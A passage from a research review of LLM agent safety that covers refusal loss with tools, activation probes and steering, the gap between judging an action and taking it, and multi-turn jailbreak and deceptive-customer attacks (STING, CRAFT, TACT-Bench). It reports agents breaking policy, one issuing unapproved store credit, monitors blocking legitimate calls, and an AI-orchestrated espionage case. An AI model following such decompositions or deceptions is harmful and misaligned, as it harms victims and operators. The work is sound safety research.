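In both ablations, some parts of an agent had little effect on refusal until another part was present. Agentic framing barely affected refusal when the model had no tools. In the web-agent study, GPT-4o's refusal rate stayed at 100% when it was given a list of available actions, unless the user's goal was also in the system message.

That second result seems to conflict with the KU Leuven finding that visible tools are enough to lower refusal, as does Kumar and colleagues' test of chat models with dummy tools, which also found little change. One possible explanation is that browser actions such as clicking and typing are generic, whereas the KU Leuven models saw functions made for the harmful task. Another is format, which had a large effect in Pan and colleagues' work. Their test with meaningless words counts somewhat against the first explanation, because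 the descriptions did about as much damage when the model could not tell what the tools were for. But they measured activations, and refusal rates might behave differently. Comparing refusal with relevant and irrelevant tools in the same format would help show which explanation is right.

The conflict may also be smaller than it looks, because Chiang and colleagues had 30 runs per set-up and could easily have missed a drop as small as Gemma-4-12B's 6 points.

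The two studies mostly tested different things. The five KU Leuven conditions keep the goal in the user's message and stop after one response, so they cannot measure the effect of the three web-agent factors. The web-agent study has no condition that gives the model tools but asks for prose. The closest overlap is the KU Leuven multi-step test, in which refusal rose for four models and fell for four compared with the single-step version. The event stream appeared to lower refusal for GPT-4o, but this test gives no sign that longer runs generally do so. However, the single-step and multi-step versions also used different prompts and tools.

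### The pull toward finishing the task

Agents also tend to continue with a task when they have good reason to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools. The requests are harmless but leave out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to withdraw all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

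A judge model rated the safety of each run from 0 to 3. Telling the agent that it could quit raised the average score by 0.17. Listing the situations in which it must quit, such as when it could not rule out harm from any available action, raised it by 0.40. Claude 4 Sonnet improved most, from 1.01 to 1.46 when told it could quit and to 2.22 when given the list. Llama 3.1 8B never quit when given the list, and its score fell slightly.

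Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act" that simply giving them the option to quit does not overcome. The safety gains from quitting are partly a result of the scoring, because an agent that stops before making a risky call gets full marks for safety. Helpfulness fell by only 0.03 points on average, but by 0.31 for GPT-4o. The scenarios also contain no malicious users, so the results show that quitting helps with ambiguous requests, not that it stops jailbreaks.

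*MobileSafetyBench* (Lee, Hahm and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that operate phones and includes some malicious instructions. The agents could always refuse a task or ask the user for consent. With a basic prompt, GPT-4o did either in only 6% of high-risk tasks. A prompt that made it write down safety considerations before planning raised this to 36% and barely lowered its completion rate on low-risk tasks, from 84% to 82%.

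When Lee and colleagues showed GPT-4o the risky content separately and asked about it, the model detected the risk in 92% of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also detected 92%, but handled 66% of cases safely as an agent, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did about equally well in both settings, at 80% and 82%. A risk is easier to detect when someone has already isolated it, so failure to act on a recognised risk does not fully explain the gaps for GPT-4o and Claude.

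Refusal may drop less in models that reason at length before acting. With the basic prompt, OpenAI's o1 refused 61% of a set of high-risk tasks without images, while GPT-4o refused 7%. Rodríguez and colleagues switched off reasoning modes where they could, so their results may overstate the drop for models that normally run with reasoning on.

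## What changes inside the model when tools are present

A model that refuses a request in chat and carries it out with tools has the same weights both times, so the difference must come from how it processes the new input. With open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, researchers can record the internal activations during a run and alter them. That lets them test three explanations:

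1. The harm signal is lost. With tools in its input, the model no longer registers that a request is harmful. If so, its activations should look much the same for harmful and benign requests.
2. The threshold is higher. The model registers the harm but needs more of it before refusing. Its activations should still rank harmful requests above benign ones, but at the same internal level of harm it should refuse less often with tools.
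3. The judgement has weak control. The model can judge that an action is harmful, but the judgement has little effect on what it does. Altering the judgement internally should change the model's verdict and barely change its action.

More than one of these could be partly true.

### Reading and changing activations

A model stores a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. This running total is called the residual stream, and in Qwen3-32B it has 5,120 numbers per token. Researchers usually read it at the last token of the input, just before the model starts to refuse, answer or call a tool.

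To find a pattern that tracks harm, they run many harmful and benign requests, average the activations of each group and subtract one average from the other. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) follows Arditi and colleagues, who in 2024 used this difference of means to find a refusal direction in chat models. Removing the direction suppressed refusal, and adding it made models refuse harmless requests. At a given layer, the formula is:

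`r = (mean harmful activation − mean benign activation) / length of that difference`

The projection of a new activation x onto r, written x · r, measures how strongly the pattern is present. Researchers test how well this projection ranks requests with the AUROC (or AUC), the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random benign one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

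A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a label such as "harmful". It can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information it detects. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe separated hazardous from benign medical cases in Qwen 2.5 7B with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's written answers caught only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper calls this a 53-point gap between knowledge and action, but that figure is the difference between two different kinds of measure. AUROC measures only ranking, while the share of hazards caught also depends on the model's threshold, so a model with perfect ranking could catch almost none if its threshold were very high.

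Testing whether the model uses a direction requires an intervention:

- Ablation removes the direction from the activation: `x − (x · r) r`.
- Steering adds a chosen amount c of it: `x + c r`.
- Activation patching copies a value from one run into another. In the bank example, a researcher would record the projection when the employee asks for the transfer in chat, set the tool run's projection to that value, and see whether the transfer call disappears.

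### Restoring the chat signal

Gupta and colleagues computed a direction from harmful and benign chat prompts and measured projections onto it in the tool runs of their five models. On harmful requests, the average projection was lower with tools than in chat for every model except Llama, which showed no measurable change. Within the tool runs, a lower projection predicted an unsafe call in all five models.

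They then patched the projection back to its value in the matching chat run. The last two columns below split the reversed calls by what the model did instead, and may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Model | AUC for predicting an unsafe call | Unsafe calls reversed | Made a safe call | Made no call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.81 | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.76 | 20% | 6% | 13% |
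| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.86 | 13% | 3% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.79 | 90% | 3% | 87% |
| Command R 7B | 0.77 | 34% | 6% | 29% |

Patching reversed only a minority of unsafe calls in four of the five models, so the drop in this signal does not explain most of the failures. The test was weak for Llama, though, because its projection had barely fallen on average and there was little to restore. The high AUC suggests that the signal may still matter.

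Most reversals came from the model making no call at all. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction governs whether a model acts, not how safely it acts. But making no call is usually the right response to a harmful request, so the intervention is mainly a concern if it also stops harmless calls. Their steering experiments show that it often does. A strong push along the direction cut Mistral's unsafe calls from 27% of harmful requests to 1%, but also cut its tool use on benign requests from 51% to 5%. A weaker push lowered unsafe calls to 17% and left benign tool use intact. In Qwen, the strongest push that still produced coherent text cut unsafe calls from 54% to 24% and benign tool use from 66% to 48%. The direction therefore has some influence on harmful calls in particular, but no setting removed nearly all of them without also removing too much benign tool use.

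Gemma's 90% is weak evidence of an exception because it comes from only about 40 unsafe calls. Steering Gemma along the same direction removed 82% of its benign tool calls, so patching may have suppressed its tool use in general.

It is also doubtful that this is a refusal direction in every model. Ablating it in chat lowered refusal of harmful requests in Command R (from 68% to 33%), Mistral and Llama, as expected. Contrary to expectation, refusal rose from 78% to 94% in Qwen, and from 66% to 100% in Gemma with a slightly adjusted version of the direction. Ablating a random direction changed refusal by no more than 2 points in any model, so these effects are real. A standard check requires that ablating a refusal direction hardly affects answers to harmless prompts, and only Command R's direction passed. Qwen and Llama had other layers that passed, so choosing the layer by this check might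 have given cleaner results for them. No layer in the range searched passed for Mistral or Gemma.

*Before Retrieval Begins* also reports mixed results, for seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. It derives a text-refusal direction by contrasting refusals with compliant answers when no tool is present. Steering along this direction changed how often four of the seven models called a web-retrieval tool, but the effect varied in size and even in sign. In some models, refusing in text and declining to call a tool seem to rely partly on the same mechanisms.

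### A lower signal can still rank requests

Tools appear to suppress the signal in Gupta and colleagues' experiments, whereas Rodríguez and colleagues report that information about harm survives when tools are present. The conflict looks larger than it is because the two papers use different terms for the same calculation. Both subtract the average for benign requests from the average for harmful ones, but Gupta's team calls the result a refusal direction and Rodríguez's team calls it a harm direction.

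Rodríguez and colleagues define a refusal direction as the difference between harmful requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it carried out. In chat, they could estimate this direction for only two of their eight models, because the others refused almost every harmful request. Where both papers could compare the two kinds of direction, the directions were closely aligned, so the definitions alone do not explain why the papers reached different conclusions.

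The papers draw their conclusions from different properties of the signal. Its average level can drop without changing how it ranks requests. Suppose two harmful requests score 8 and 6 in chat, two benign ones score 3 and 1, and the model refuses anything above 5. If tools lower every score by 4, the harmful requests score 4 and 2 and the benign ones −1 and −3. Both harmful requests still rank above both benign ones, but the model no longer refuses them because their scores are below 5.

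In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show the same thing in a calibration test with real activations. They trained a probe on prompts that asked Qwen3-32B to judge whether an action was allowed, then applied it to prompts that asked the model to choose an action. The probe ranked the new cases perfectly (AUROC 1.000) but classified only 50% of them correctly, which is chance. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy to 97.2% without changing the probe.

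Rodríguez and colleagues also found a lower average harm projection with tools. In their seven dense models, which use all their weights for every token, the projection was lower with tools for 81% to 100% of requests. But when they compared the shift from chat to tools along the harm direction with the shift along 400 random directions, it was unremarkable in every model, between the 26th and 60th percentiles. Adding tools moves the activations a lot overall, and some of that movement happens to lower the harm projection. Gupta and colleagues report no such comparison for their drop, so "suppression" may suggest a more targeted effect than the data support. Even an untargeted drop could reduce refusal if later layers compare the harm projection with a fixed cut-off.

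Llama 3.1 70B is the only model in both papers, and their results for it partly agree. The cosine similarity between its chat and tool directions was 0.21 in one paper and 0.26 in the other, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Even so, the KU Leuven chat direction separated harmful from benign tool requests with an AUROC of 0.894, slightly below its 0.937 in chat. The papers disagree on whether the average fell, possibly because they used different requests and layers, or because the KU Leuven measurement of the shift used a direction pooled across chat and tools.

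### How much of the harm signal survives

Across the eight models, the chat direction had an AUROC of 0.758 to 0.913 on tool prompts, compared with 0.811 to 0.947 on chat prompts, so it kept most of its ranking ability.

The loss was larger when Pan and colleagues applied a chat direction to full agent prompts. The AUROC fell from 0.927 to 0.740 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.901 to 0.786 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.921 to 0.815 for Mistral-7B. These figures overstate how much information was lost, because the AUROC also falls when the signal moves to a different direction. When they computed a new direction from Llama's agent prompts, the AUROC recovered to 0.834, so about half of the fall came from the signal moving. The KU Leuven results for the same Llama model are similar, at 0.947 in chat, 0.809 with the chat direction on tool prompts, and 0.892 with a direction computed from tool prompts.

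Part of this loss comes from the format of the tool descriptions, which lowers refusal, as described in the previous section. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching from plain text to JSON moved the activations for harmful requests away from the refusal direction at every layer. Steering against this shift reduced harmful tool use and increased refusals, so the shift causes at least part of the unsafe behaviour. This is compatible with the comparison against random directions, because that comparison covered the whole change from chat to tools, not just the format.

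Losing the signal that separates harmful from benign requests is not the main reason models refuse less with tools, because the signal that survives is too strong. In the clearest case, the KU Leuven experiment on leaking private information, Qwen3-8B refused 86% of the harmful requests in chat and none with tools, yet a direction computed from the tool prompts separated harmful from benign requests with an AUROC of 1.000. The direction may have picked up on wording, since the benign requests explicitly said that the message should contain no private information, but the information needed to tell the requests apart was clearly available.

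The models' behaviour also shows that they still respond to harm in requests. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, seven models received the same web address with either a harmful request or a request for a summary. They called the retrieval tool for 95% to 100% of the summary requests but only 8% to 90% of the harmful ones.

### A higher threshold for refusal

Rodríguez and colleagues tested the threshold explanation by plotting the probability of refusal against the harm projection. With tools, the models complied with low-scoring requests and switched fairly abruptly to refusing as the score rose. All eight crossed a 50% refusal rate within the range of harmful requests. In chat, refusal was high across the range, and five models were more likely than not to refuse even the lowest-scoring harmful requests. For the lowest-scoring third of requests, refusal was 43 to 98 percentage points higher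 in chat than with tools.

A general fall in the projection cannot produce this pattern. If tools lowered every score, a tool request would be more harmful than a chat request with the same score, so the model should refuse it more often, but the model refused tool requests less often.

The chat refusals that came from a lack of tools are a more serious problem. They would not depend on how harmful the request was, so they would keep the chat line high and flat, as the plots show, and would matter most for the mildest requests. The size of the threshold gap is therefore uncertain for models that rarely mentioned harm when refusing. The result is more convincing for Qwen3-8B, which nearly always mentioned harm. Repeating the plots with only the chat refusals that mention harm would help show how large the gap is.

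Refusals with tools were also easier to break, as one would expect if they were closer to the threshold. For each model, Rodríguez and colleagues took 8 to 12 requests that it refused both in chat and with tools, and ran an automated attack that searches for text to add to the request. Within 40 search steps, the attack broke 83% to 100% of the tool refusals in five models. It broke at most 25% of the chat refusals in four of those models, but 92% in the fifth, Ministral-3-8B. The attack was least successful on the two Gemma 4 models, where it broke 20% and 25% of the tool refusals and none of the chat refusals. It aimed for a harmful tool call when tools were present and an agreeable opening phrase in chat, and one may be easier to produce than the other. But ablating a refusal direction also broke tool refusals at a lower dose than chat refusals in every model where it broke both.

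### Different neurons carry the signal

The harm signal also comes from partly different neurons when tools are present. For each neuron in four late layers, Rodríguez and colleagues measured how much more it added to the harm direction on harmful requests than on benign ones. In the dense models, these per-neuron differences had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 between two separate halves of the requests within one setting, but only 0.11 to 0.45 between chat and tools.

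To test whether the difference was causal, they picked the neurons that contributed relatively more in one setting than in the other and fixed their activity at its average for benign requests. In all seven dense models, fixing 800 or more neurons reduced each setting's harm signal more when the neurons were picked for that setting than when they were picked for the other. The result was not consistent for attention heads, which move information between tokens, or for gpt-oss-20b, which routes each token through only some of its weights.

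The experiment measured the harm signal in the final layer, not refusal. It shows that different neurons help produce the signal with tools than in chat, but not that this makes the models refuse less. It does suggest that a safeguard that monitors or strengthens neurons found in chat may miss some that matter with tools.

### Judging an action and choosing it

Chen and colleagues tested the third explanation most directly. They wrote scenarios in a simulated workspace where an action is technically possible but breaks a stated policy, for example on consent or approval. In one prompt they asked the model to label the action ALLOW or BLOCK, and in another they gave it the same scenario and asked for its next action. Qwen3-32B correctly judged that the action should be blocked but still preferred to take it in 16 of the 60 test scenarios, Mistral Small 3.2 did so in 35, and Gemma 3 27B did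 so in all 60.

Information about safety was still present when the models chose an action. Probes trained only on the judgement prompts separated safe from unsafe cases in the action prompts, with AUROCs of 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral, even for scenario types absent from their training data. These are the best results across layers, so they are somewhat optimistic.

For each model, Chen and colleagues then computed one direction that efficiently pushes the verdict towards BLOCK and another that efficiently pushes the model away from the unsafe action. They applied both at the same strength while the model was choosing an action. The judgement direction had 2.1% of the action direction's effect in Qwen, 3.6% in Gemma and 1.0% in Mistral. In Gemma, it pushed the model slightly towards the unsafe action.

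These percentages may overstate the separation, because the action direction was built to change the action and nearly any other direction would do poorly against it. A further experiment included a fairer comparison, a random direction. The model's input contained a BLOCK verdict followed by a request for its final action, and the researchers altered the activations just before the verdict. The judgement direction pushed the internal verdict strongly towards BLOCK in all 60 cases, but its effect on the later action was statistically indistinguishable from that of the random direction.

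That supports weak control, but it is still unclear what the direction represents. It is whatever most efficiently makes the word BLOCK more likely than ALLOW, so it may have more to do with producing the word than with assessing the action. The researchers tried to get around this by swapping in natural activations from a matching scenario where the action was allowed, or the reverse. With the written verdict fixed, the swaps had almost no effect on the action. But they also moved the verdict by at most 0.41 on average on a log-probability scale, compared with about 4 to 19 for the artificial push, so they cannot show much about how judgement affects action.

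A written verdict had a much clearer effect. Putting "BLOCK" instead of "ALLOW" in the prompt before the model chose an action shifted all three models away from the unsafe option, roughly as much as the action direction did. In Mistral, 10 of the 120 natural swaps changed the written verdict that the model then read, and those swaps shifted the action strongly. The other 110 had almost no effect. So a model's judgement may influence its action mainly when it appears in the text the model reads next. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found something similar in a simple grid world, where editing an agent's written reasoning changed its choices far more than editing a hidden representation did.

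Weak control and a higher refusal threshold are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. If a model's judgement of harm has only a small influence on its actions, the model will refuse only when the harm signal is very strong, and a plot of refusal against harm will show a higher threshold. Steering can help separate the two. Gupta and colleagues found that adding the harmful-minus-benign direction reduced unsafe tool calls, so control is weak but not absent, at least for that direction in their models.

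### Longer tasks and models that reason

All of these internal measurements come from open-weight models, because outside researchers cannot inspect or edit the activations of closed ones. Nobody has shown that current frontier models work the same way.

Most of the measurements cover a single decision with simulated tools. Chen and colleagues compared the probabilities of a few prepared actions and did not let the model write its own. A small shift in those probabilities may not change which action the model would take. In a longer task, the results of earlier tool calls enter the model's input and could strengthen or weaken the harm signal.

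*SEAM* (2026) offers behavioural evidence from longer tasks, in which agents operate websites through a screen. In one task, booking an MRI scan is dangerous because the patient has a pacemaker. The agents often wrote down the conflict but confirmed the harmful action anyway. They did so in 81% to 87% of harmful runs for DeepSeek-1017 at its default setting, 62% for Qwen3.8-Max and 50% for GLM-5.3-Flash. This fits weak control, although writing down a concern is not always enough to prevent the action. An explicit BLOCK just before the decision may have more influence than a remark in the middle of a long chain of reasoning.

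Lost information may matter more in these tasks than in single decisions. When asked whether to proceed, agents said to stop in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks if the crucial fact about the person was on the current screen, but in only 2% to 14% if they had read it several screens earlier.

Refusal may also need a different explanation in models that reason in writing before they act, which these experiments mostly left out. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that in reasoning models, both the activations and the written reasoning carry the decision to refuse. Steering the activations was more effective when the model could rewrite its reasoning to match than when the original reasoning stayed in place.

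## Harmful tasks spread over several turns

A user can split a harmful task across several messages. Suppose the bank employee makes three requests over a morning: find the approval ticket for a $40,000 payment to a supplier, update the supplier's bank details, and pay the supplier with that ticket attached. If the new details are for the employee's own account, the bank loses $40,000.

A filter that checks one message at a time would probably pass all three messages, because each is ordinary office work. The forbidden-action rule would also pass the transfer, since the ticket field contains a real ticket. But a manager approved a payment to a different account, which someone can detect only by comparing the calls.

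Sometimes the tool calls alone are not enough to judge what an agent did. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated shop that sends a password-reset link to an email address on the customer's record. Every argument in the call is valid, but the customer has said in the conversation that she no longer has access to that inbox.

### Splitting a task into steps

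*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026), an ICML paper from a team centred on the Swiss university EPFL, measures how much a multi-turn approach helps an attacker. Its attack system, STING, uses one model to invent a harmless-looking persona and a plan that divides the task into steps. Another model plays the persona and talks to the agent. After each reply, two judge models check whether the agent refused and whether it completed the current step. The attacker then rewords its request or moves on to the next step. A plan can take up to ten turns, and STING tries up to ten plans.

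The test used 176 prompts, covering 44 harmful behaviours from AgentHarm in four wordings each. The scores below, out of 100, measure how much of the harmful task the agent completed, according to AgentHarm's hand-written checks on tools, arguments and results.

| Model | Single prompt | STING, up to 5 plans | STING, up to 10 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
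| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 |

With ten plans, the score roughly doubled for Qwen, DeepSeek and Claude. Gemini's five-point gain is within the margin of error.

Filters on individual messages did little to stop STING. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier for jailbreak attempts, lowered Qwen's score by 4% in English and by less in six other languages. OpenAI's moderation service, which checked both the attacker's messages and the agent's replies, lowered it by 10% on average. A system message telling the agent to refuse if the conversation as a whole revealed a harmful plan lowered it by 37%, but also reduced performance on harmless tasks by about 6%. The same message lowered GPT-5.1's score in English by only 14%.

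These results fit the idea that harm is easier to recognise in a whole conversation, but they don't establish it. Talokar and colleagues report the filters' effect on harmful tasks only for STING. Prompt Guard might also miss many of the single prompts, because a plain harmful request doesn't have to look like a jailbreak attempt.

### How soon an attack succeeds

Talokar and colleagues record which plan was the first to work, because a success rate is the same whether a model is jailbroken by the first plan or the tenth. They analyse the results with methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive.

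In this invented example, an attacker tries up to five plans on each of five requests:

| Request | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Plan 4 | Plan 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | works | | | | |
| B | fails | works | | | |
| C | fails | fails | fails | works | |
| D | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| E | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| **Share jailbroken so far** | 20% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% |

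Requests D and E are censored, meaning that a sixth plan might have worked but nobody tried one. Leaving them out would put the average first success at plan 2.3 and make the model look weaker than it is. The calculation therefore includes them as requests that had not succeeded after five plans.

Adding up the bottom row gives the paper's summary measure, Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery:

`0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2`

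A model that also complied with three of the five requests, but only on the fourth plan for one and the fifth plan for the other two, would score 0.8. The measure counts plans, not turns, so a plan that works after three messages counts the same as one that works after ten.

In English, STING succeeded within ten plans on about 85% of prompts with Qwen, 68% with DeepSeek, 60% with Gemini, 44% with GPT-5.1 and 29% with Claude. The judge that checks each step determines these rates, and it reads only the conversation text. It can therefore count a plan as complete when the model answered from its own knowledge without using the tools, so the success rate can move differently from the AgentHarm score. When prompts named the tools to use, GPT-5.1's AgentHarm score rose from 31 to 37, but its success rate fell from 50% to 39%.

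### Seven languages

Earlier studies found that chat models were easier to jailbreak in languages with little training data. Talokar and colleagues tested three agents in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu, and found no consistent pattern of this kind. Across languages, jailbreak success rates ranged from 80% to 89% for Qwen, 44% to 53% for GPT-5.1 and 60% to 69% for Gemini.

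There were some exceptions. Attacks on Gemini succeeded sooner in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, while attacks on Qwen took longer in Hindi and Telugu. Qwen's result seems to reflect poor tool use more than caution, since it often called the tools without achieving the attacker's goal. Attacks on both GPT-5.1 and Gemini succeeded least often in English, so testing only in English could slightly understate the risk.

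GPT-5.1 complied with 77% of prompts in at least one of the seven languages. An attacker who switches languages might achieve this rate, but the measure allows seven times as many attempts as testing in a single language.

### Talking an agent out of its policy

Some attackers are customers who lie to get something a company's rules forbid. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) presents CRAFT, an automated customer of this kind built at IBM. CRAFT reads the company's policy, finds the rules that block its request, and plans what false story to tell and which facts to leave out. The tests use 20 airline tasks and 30 shop tasks adapted from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. An attack succeeds only if the agent takes the specific action the policy forbids, such as cancelling an ineligible ticket.

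With GPT-4o as both customer and agent, CRAFT succeeded in 70.0% of airline attempts. A customer with no plan to deceive succeeded in 42.5%, so the agent often broke the policy without any manipulation. Removing the part of CRAFT that plans the false story lowered its success rate to 46.6%.

The shop tasks tested a simpler rule, which required the agent to verify a customer's identity before taking sensitive actions. GPT-4o broke it in only 2.5% of attempts, but Qwen2.5 broke it in 31.7%. GPT-4o may have done better here than in the airline tasks because the shop agent had a tool for checking identity, whereas an airline agent may take a customer's word about insurance or illness.

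CRAFT's customer has the unusual advantage of knowing the full policy. In TACT-Bench, the customer has to learn the rules from the agent's replies and adapts its story as it goes. Hashemi Rad and colleagues wrote 17 attack scenarios for a simulated shop and expanded them to 2,024 tasks by changing names, orders and styles of speech, and by combining attacks with other requests. The tasks are therefore much less varied than one would expect from their number.

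Six models failed 39.3% of the basic attacks on average. A failure can mean that the agent broke the policy, but also that it never completed the legitimate alternative that the customer accepts after giving up. The breakdown changes the picture considerably:

| Model | Broke the policy | Left legitimate request undone | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 24.8% | 23.5% | 48.4% |
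| GPT-OSS-120B | 23.5% | 23.5% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.5% | 19.0% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.4% | 23.5% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.4% | 20.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.0% | 22.2% | 28.2% |

On average, the agents broke the policy in 17.3% of runs. Failing to give a customer a permitted refund is a fault, but it should be measured separately from being persuaded to give a forbidden one. Combining the two makes Opus look much closer to the other models than it is on violations.

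In one run, a customer asked DeepSeek for store credit that needed prior approval. The agent correctly refused twice. The customer then suggested that its records might be out of date, and the agent issued the credit to see whether the system would reject it. The system didn't, and the agent treated this as proof that the approval existed.

Agents also failed more often when the customer began with an unrelated, legitimate request. The failure rate rose for all six models, to an average of 56.3%. Repeating the full policy before the attack did not help the two models tested this way.

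Checking each call before it ran reduced policy violations but did not eliminate them. Fixed rules that compared calls with the shop's records cut violations from 17.3% to 8.4%. A language model that read the whole conversation cut them only slightly further, to 6.6%, and in 8.1% of harmless conversations it blocked legitimate calls and never let them through.

### Breaking a policy and causing serious harm

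Breaking a company's policy is a different kind of failure from causing serious harm. Some shops accept late returns and others don't, so the agent has to follow the policy it was given and verify what the customer says. Persuading it to accept a late return is not a jailbreak in the usual sense, because no developer trained the model to refuse late returns. AgentHarm's requests are harmful whatever the operator's policy, and the agent has to recognise that.

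Some cases break an organization's rules and may also harm people. TACT-Bench includes attempts to change an account's recovery email, which could give a stranger control of the account, and attempts to obtain a record of pharmacy purchases. A transfer without a ticket breaks an internal rule and may also be theft.

The overall failure rate gives these cases no extra weight. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash never failed the late-return scenario but failed every run of the account-recovery one. A run can also fail because the model leaves a legitimate request undone, so they didn't necessarily give the account away every time. Opus failed every run of two scenarios, up to 18 runs in total, but made a forbidden call in only nine runs of the whole test, so at least some of those failures must have been legitimate requests left undone.

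A high rate of policy violations is therefore weak evidence that an agent would help with a serious crime. In both cases, the agent may be acting on a story it has not checked, but we would need to test the same models on both to see how closely they are related.

### More turns or more attempts

STING outscores single prompts partly because it gets more attempts. Its score is the best result from up to ten plans, while each single prompt is run once. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn attacks, warns that one attack may outperform another simply because it has a larger search budget.

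More attempts are not enough to raise the score, though. Talokar and colleagues also gave X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack designed for chatbots, five plans and the same tools, and it scored lower than the single prompts on all five models.

CRAFT's results allow a rough comparison, which favours the simpler attack by giving an ordinary customer four tries and CRAFT one. CRAFT still succeeded more often against three of five airline agents, while the ordinary customer did better against GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Several of these differences are small, given only 20 tasks, but planning seems to help in a way that repetition alone does not.

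In TACT-Bench, every attack had the same limit of 50 steps, and none reached it. The adaptive customer caused more failures than four other attacks, whose failure rates averaged 20% to 25%, but it also averaged 8.7 turns, compared with 4.1 to 6.5 for the others. A more useful test spread the same request and facts over more turns. For Mistral and GPT-5.6 Sol, this raised the average from 8.4 turns to 12.1, while the failure rate went from 42.2% to 39.9%, so extra turns did not help the attack when they brought no new arguments.

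In chat models, by contrast, *MultiBreak* (2026) found that conversations succeeded more often than single prompts when each got one attempt, and that the margin grew with the number of turns. However, the benchmark groups its conversations by how many turns a successful jailbreak needed, so it may favour conversations that had already worked on some model.

A fair test for agents would give the single-prompt attacker ten differently worded prompts for each behaviour and keep the best score, as STING does with its plans. The same model should write both sets of attacks. If the scores matched, STING's gain would come from retrying. If STING still scored higher, splitting the task probably hides something that is visible in a single prompt. A stricter test would also equalise the number of messages, since ten plans can use up to 100 messages. Existing results suggest that STING would keep some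 advantage, but probably less than the doubling it reports for three models.

### A reported case of misuse

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. In its summary, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, the law firm Paul, Weiss writes that a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, posed as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests, and that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation against about 30 targets.

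## How adversarial prompt suites are built

A prompt suite is a fixed collection of harmful tasks, wordings, tools and harmless controls. Its builders' choices affect every attack success rate it produces, and those choices vary considerably across three suites from earlier sections. AgentHarm tests tasks that take several calls to simulated tools, while BrowserART mostly tests agents on mock-up websites. Gupta and colleagues' suite for *Behavior Beyond Text* uses a factorial design, covering every combination of a few chosen factors.

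| | AgentHarm | BrowserART | Factorial suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 110 base tasks in 4 versions each | 100 behaviours | 384 requests in 3 forms each |
| Coverage | 11 harm categories | 47 behaviours that spread harmful content, 53 that do harm through clicks and other actions | Finance, healthcare, education, law |
| Origin | All new | 46 new, 54 adapted from chat suites | All new |
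| Tools | 104 simulated functions | A browser, with 40 synthetic websites | 20 functions that never run |
| Harmless controls | One for each task | 10 tasks | One for each harmful prompt |

### Choosing harms and writing behaviours

Builders first decide which harms to include. Andriushchenko and colleagues followed the terms of use of large AI providers and wrote ten base tasks in each of 11 categories, from fraud and cybercrime to copyright and terrorism. Some suites include requests that not every developer wants its model to refuse. For example, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that AdvBench, a popular chat suite, has questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries.

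The mix of categories also affects the average score, because refusal rates differ between categories. AgentHarm gives copyright the same weight as terrorism. Kumar and colleagues took only the categories closest to online activity from two older chat suites, HarmBench and AirBench 2024. None of the three suites can therefore estimate how often a model complies with harmful requests in general.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tried generating behaviours with language models but found the results unrealistic, so they wrote the tasks by hand and had someone other than the writer review each one. Because the tasks are openly malicious, refusal is clearly the right response, but the tasks can't show how a model handles an attacker who hides the purpose of a request, as in the previous section.

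Adapting chat behaviours is quicker than writing new ones, but it could exaggerate the gap between chat and agent refusal rates. Developers may have trained their models on the public chat versions, which would raise refusal rates in chat more than in the browser. Comparing the gap for BrowserART's 54 adapted behaviours with the gap for its 46 new ones would test this.

### Supplying tools, websites and data

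AgentHarm's tools are short programs that imitate real services and have no outside effects. One simulated search tool checks whether the query contains a particular word and, if so, returns a fixed list of addresses. A model that omits the word gets no results and may fail the task for a reason unrelated to safety. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed most tools so that an agent can recover from mistakes like this. They describe the tasks as proxies for harm that are easier than real tasks and less realistic.

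Other simulations are cruder. Cartagena and Teixeira's mock tools return all their data regardless of the query, so a model that queries a narrow, permitted part of a record still receives the rest. Gupta and colleagues never run the tool calls, so their suite cannot test what a model would do after receiving a result.

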